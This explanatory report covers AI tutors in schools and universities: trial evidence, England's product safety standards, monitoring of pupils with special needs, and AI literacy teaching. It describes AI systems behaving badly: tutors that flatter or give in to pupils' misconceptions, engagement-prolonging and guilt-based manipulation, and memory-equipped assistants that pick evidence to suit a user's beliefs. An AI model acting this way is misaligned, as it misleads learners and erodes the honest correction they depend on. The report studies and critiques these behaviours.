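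Teachers can also steer students towards the better uses. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most of the scores came from supervised written exams.

Current models can match human tutors over short periods. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared an hour of AI tutoring, an hour with a human expert and no tutoring among 2,383 students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than no tutoring, and statistically matched human tutoring. The students took the test immediately afterwards, so the result is only weak evidence of how much they would remember later.

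Two trials come closest to isolating the effect of personalisation, and their results conflict. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) describes a second trial by Eedi and Google DeepMind, with 1,179 pupils in ten British schools. After a mistake, pupils got either standard practice materials, a chat with a human tutor, a chat with an AI tutor, or a chat with an AI tutor that also had a summary of their past misconceptions and work habits. Pupils answered similar follow-up questions correctly 56% to 58% of the time after any of the three kinds of tutoring, compared with 43% after standard practice. The personal summary made little difference. After ten weeks, no kind of tutoring had raised scores on a broad maths test above those from standard practice.

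In the Taipei trial, all pupils had the same chatbot for five months. Half followed a fixed sequence of problems, while software chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half. Among the 770 pupils in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. That would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 56th percentile.

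The difference probably lies in what the personal information changed. Eedi's chatbot already had information on the misconception behind each wrong answer, so a summary of the pupil's history added little to the conversation. In Taipei, the personal information determined which problems pupils practised. A tutor may therefore need a good record of a pupil's schoolwork but little else about the pupil, which would help protect the pupil's privacy.

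Most of the safety evidence from Eedi's trials comes from AI tutors supervised by humans. In the first trial, with 165 pupils, human tutors approved 76.4% of the AI's messages unchanged or with only one or two characters altered. A later review found no harmful content and five factual errors among 3,617 drafts, but the review examined only messages that tutors had changed. According to The 74, Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 pupils in September in which the AI talks to them directly and humans step in only if a conversation goes wrong.

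The British government plans to offer AI tutoring to disadvantaged pupils and has chosen six companies to help develop it (*Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, Computer Weekly, 2026). *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that tutors worry the tools will lack human oversight. Their concern is reasonable, since results obtained while a human approves every message don't show that an AI tutor is safe without supervision.

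### England's product standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards for AI tools in English schools and colleges. A January 2026 update added sections on manipulation, mental health, and emotional and cognitive development. These sections address the problems of personalised chatbots more directly than most of the laws described earlier.

To avoid manipulation, products should not flatter pupils, show unjustified confidence, claim that classmates have already finished, or use guilt or fear to motivate them. Designers should not prolong use to increase engagement or revenue, steer users towards paid options with biased wording, or mix teaching with advertising. This section covers tools for teachers as well as pupils.

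The emotional development section is meant to stop a tutor from becoming a companion. The tutor should avoid "I think", human-like names and avatars, except in clearly marked role-play such as language practice. It should not invite personal disclosures or suggest that nobody else will understand. When pupils try to leave, it should let them go without changing its manner, which would rule out the farewell tactics of companion apps. Products should also have time limits that only staff can override. They may retain what a pupil says only if it is directly relevant to learning or needed for monitoring.

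Under the cognitive development section, tutors should start with hints and give a full solution only after a real attempt. Products should also report when pupils hand their thinking over to the software, for example by pasting in an answer. There are signs that many pupils already do this elsewhere. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes research in which the average time American high school students spent on maths word problems fell by 31% between early 2023 and late 2025, while time on graphing problems hardly changed. The researchers suspect that some students used AI to answer the word problems.

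The standards ban sycophancy but set no test or maximum failure rate, so a supplier whose tutor gives in to one student in seven could still claim to comply. They also have no section on one-sided answers, although a history or politics tutor could easily leave out other viewpoints.

### What is binding and what a school can check

UNESCO's *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023) is mainly for governments. It recommends a minimum age of 13 for using these tools and asks institutions to check that a tool is ethical and suits their teaching before adopting it. It also warns that generated text can crowd out minority opinions. In 2023, Australia's education ministers approved a national framework that asks schools to use generative AI in ways that expose students to diverse ideas and perspectives. Both documents address diversity of viewpoints, which is a gap in England's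 standards, but they give software designers much less detail than those standards do about flattery, memory or emotional dependence.

None of the three is a law in its own right. In England, the binding rules come from elsewhere:

- Data protection law applies to pupils' data, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces it.
- The Online Safety Act covers AI services that search live websites or let users share content with each other, and the regulator Ofcom enforces it.
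- Equality law prohibits discrimination, including against disabled pupils.
- Staff must follow the statutory guidance *Keeping Children Safe in Education* when a safeguarding concern arises, whether or not AI is involved, as the Department for Education's *Module 3 Developing the safe use of AI in education Transcript* explains.

The product standards don't name a body to certify that tools meet them. Shortly after the standards were updated, Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools in schools didn't yet meet them. Suppliers' claims are a poor substitute for inspection. Lucas (2026) reports in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* that a government-funded pilot found most companies' claims about their products "impossible to substantiate".

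Schools can still run some checks on an AI tutor themselves. A teacher can state a common misconception, say that the class notes support it, and see whether the tutor gives in. They can also ask for a full answer without attempting the question, mention a family problem, or try to end the session. If a tutor fails in 14% of such conversations, a set of 20 has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails in 1%, all 20 will probably go well.

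A school can't easily test how an AI tutor behaves after storing months of a pupil's history, because a test account starts with none. The school would need the supplier's results from long-term use, or a contract that limits what the tutor stores. With the family's agreement, it can also ask to see everything the system holds on one pupil and check whether the system has permanently labelled the pupil because of one bad week.

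### Pupils with special educational needs

Personalisation could help these pupils most. A tutor can reword a text for a pupil with a reading difficulty, break a task into smaller steps, or explain something repeatedly without embarrassing the pupil. The trials above weren't designed to measure these benefits. Eedi's researchers think tutoring through typed chat may favour confident readers and writers, which would disadvantage many of the pupils who need the most help.

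Monitoring under England's standards could also produce false alarms about these pupils. The standards call for products to watch for long sessions, repeated greetings, reluctance to stop and signs of distress, and to alert the school's safeguarding lead to worrying patterns. An autistic pupil may greet the tutor the same way every time because they like routine. A pupil who works slowly will have longer sessions and may reach the time limit before finishing.

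Signs that pupils are handing over their thinking are equally ambiguous. The standards list pasted text and accepted auto-complete suggestions as examples. But a pupil with dyslexia may dictate an answer in another program and paste it in, or depend on word prediction to write at all. Software that counts these actions would wrongly flag this pupil as handing over their thinking, unless it also had information about their needs.

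Telling the software a pupil's diagnosis would reduce such errors, but it would create another sensitive record, and models can respond to a disclosed diagnosis with stereotyped or overcautious advice. Recording only the adjustment, such as "uses dictation" or "needs extra time", and not the reason for it is less intrusive. Staff could also agree beforehand with the pupil and family which alerts would be appropriate. Under the standards, reports on emotional engagement should describe its nature and level without revealing what the pupil wrote, which limits some of the intrusion.

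### Universities and research students

University students often use general chatbots with memory, so school product standards have little effect on them. An assistant that knows a research student's views may narrow what the student reads. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou fear that an assistant that has learned a scholar's preferred style will also start choosing evidence and counterarguments to suit the scholar's assumptions. Both work for companies that serve academic authors and publishers.

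Suppose a doctoral student believes that working from home lowers productivity, and their AI assistant has stored this belief. When the student asks for the key studies, the assistant may search for "productivity losses from remote work" and present contrary findings as exceptions. Every reference could be real and every summary accurate. A supervisor who checked the references would find nothing wrong, because checking them would not reveal which papers were missing.

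Staiman and Zhou recommend asking a question before revealing the answer one favours, and asking for criticism of the argument in a separate conversation that has no access to the first. They also suggest asking the same question with memory on and in a temporary chat, then comparing the sources and conclusions. A student who tries this should repeat each version several times, because even two chats without memory will list somewhat different sources, and only a larger difference suggests that the stored views affected the answer.

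The article is an opinion piece and cites no trial that measured scholars' reading. It relies partly on the study by Jain and colleagues, in which memory profiles made several models more agreeable. One reader objected that biased scholars aren't a problem for science as long as their biases differ, because they correct one another. This objection is fair for established researchers who argue in public, but less reassuring for a student who is still learning which positions exist. Such correction also works only if scholars keep reading work they disagree with. Staiman and Zhou therefore also want people such as colleagues, librarians and peer reviewers to remain part of the process.

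### Teaching AI literacy

AI literacy means understanding roughly how AI systems work, using them well, and judging what they produce. Lessons on sycophancy might teach students to leave their own opinion out of a question, ask for the best evidence against an answer, and check important claims against other sources.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested this kind of teaching on 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final answer. They did this twice before and twice after training. Everyone watched a short video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to watch for unearned agreement and ask for criticism.

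The training on sycophancy cut the odds that the chatbot would copy a participant's wrong item into the same position, by about three quarters relative to the other group. But the chatbot repeated users' wrong items somewhere in its advice about as often as before, and final rankings didn't improve significantly. Participants who started with worse rankings, and so most needed correction, also got worse advice.

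This preliminary study was small and its participants were about 50 years old on average, so it provides little evidence about schoolchildren. Both groups heard about sycophancy, so the study also can't show what the basic warning achieved. But its results are consistent with the earlier experiments on sponsored books and narrow searches, where awareness also gave limited protection.

Many students may already know the basics of how AI affects learning. When Contractor and Reyes asked undergraduates about this, most named both a way it helps and a way it harms, and said that the effect depends on how people use it. A lesson that repeats this will probably change little. Practice may work better, for example giving pupils a chatbot's confident reply to a wrong answer and having them find the error. Pupils need some knowledge of the subject to do that, so AI literacy can't replace teaching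 the subject, and beginners still need a tutor that corrects mistakes without being asked.
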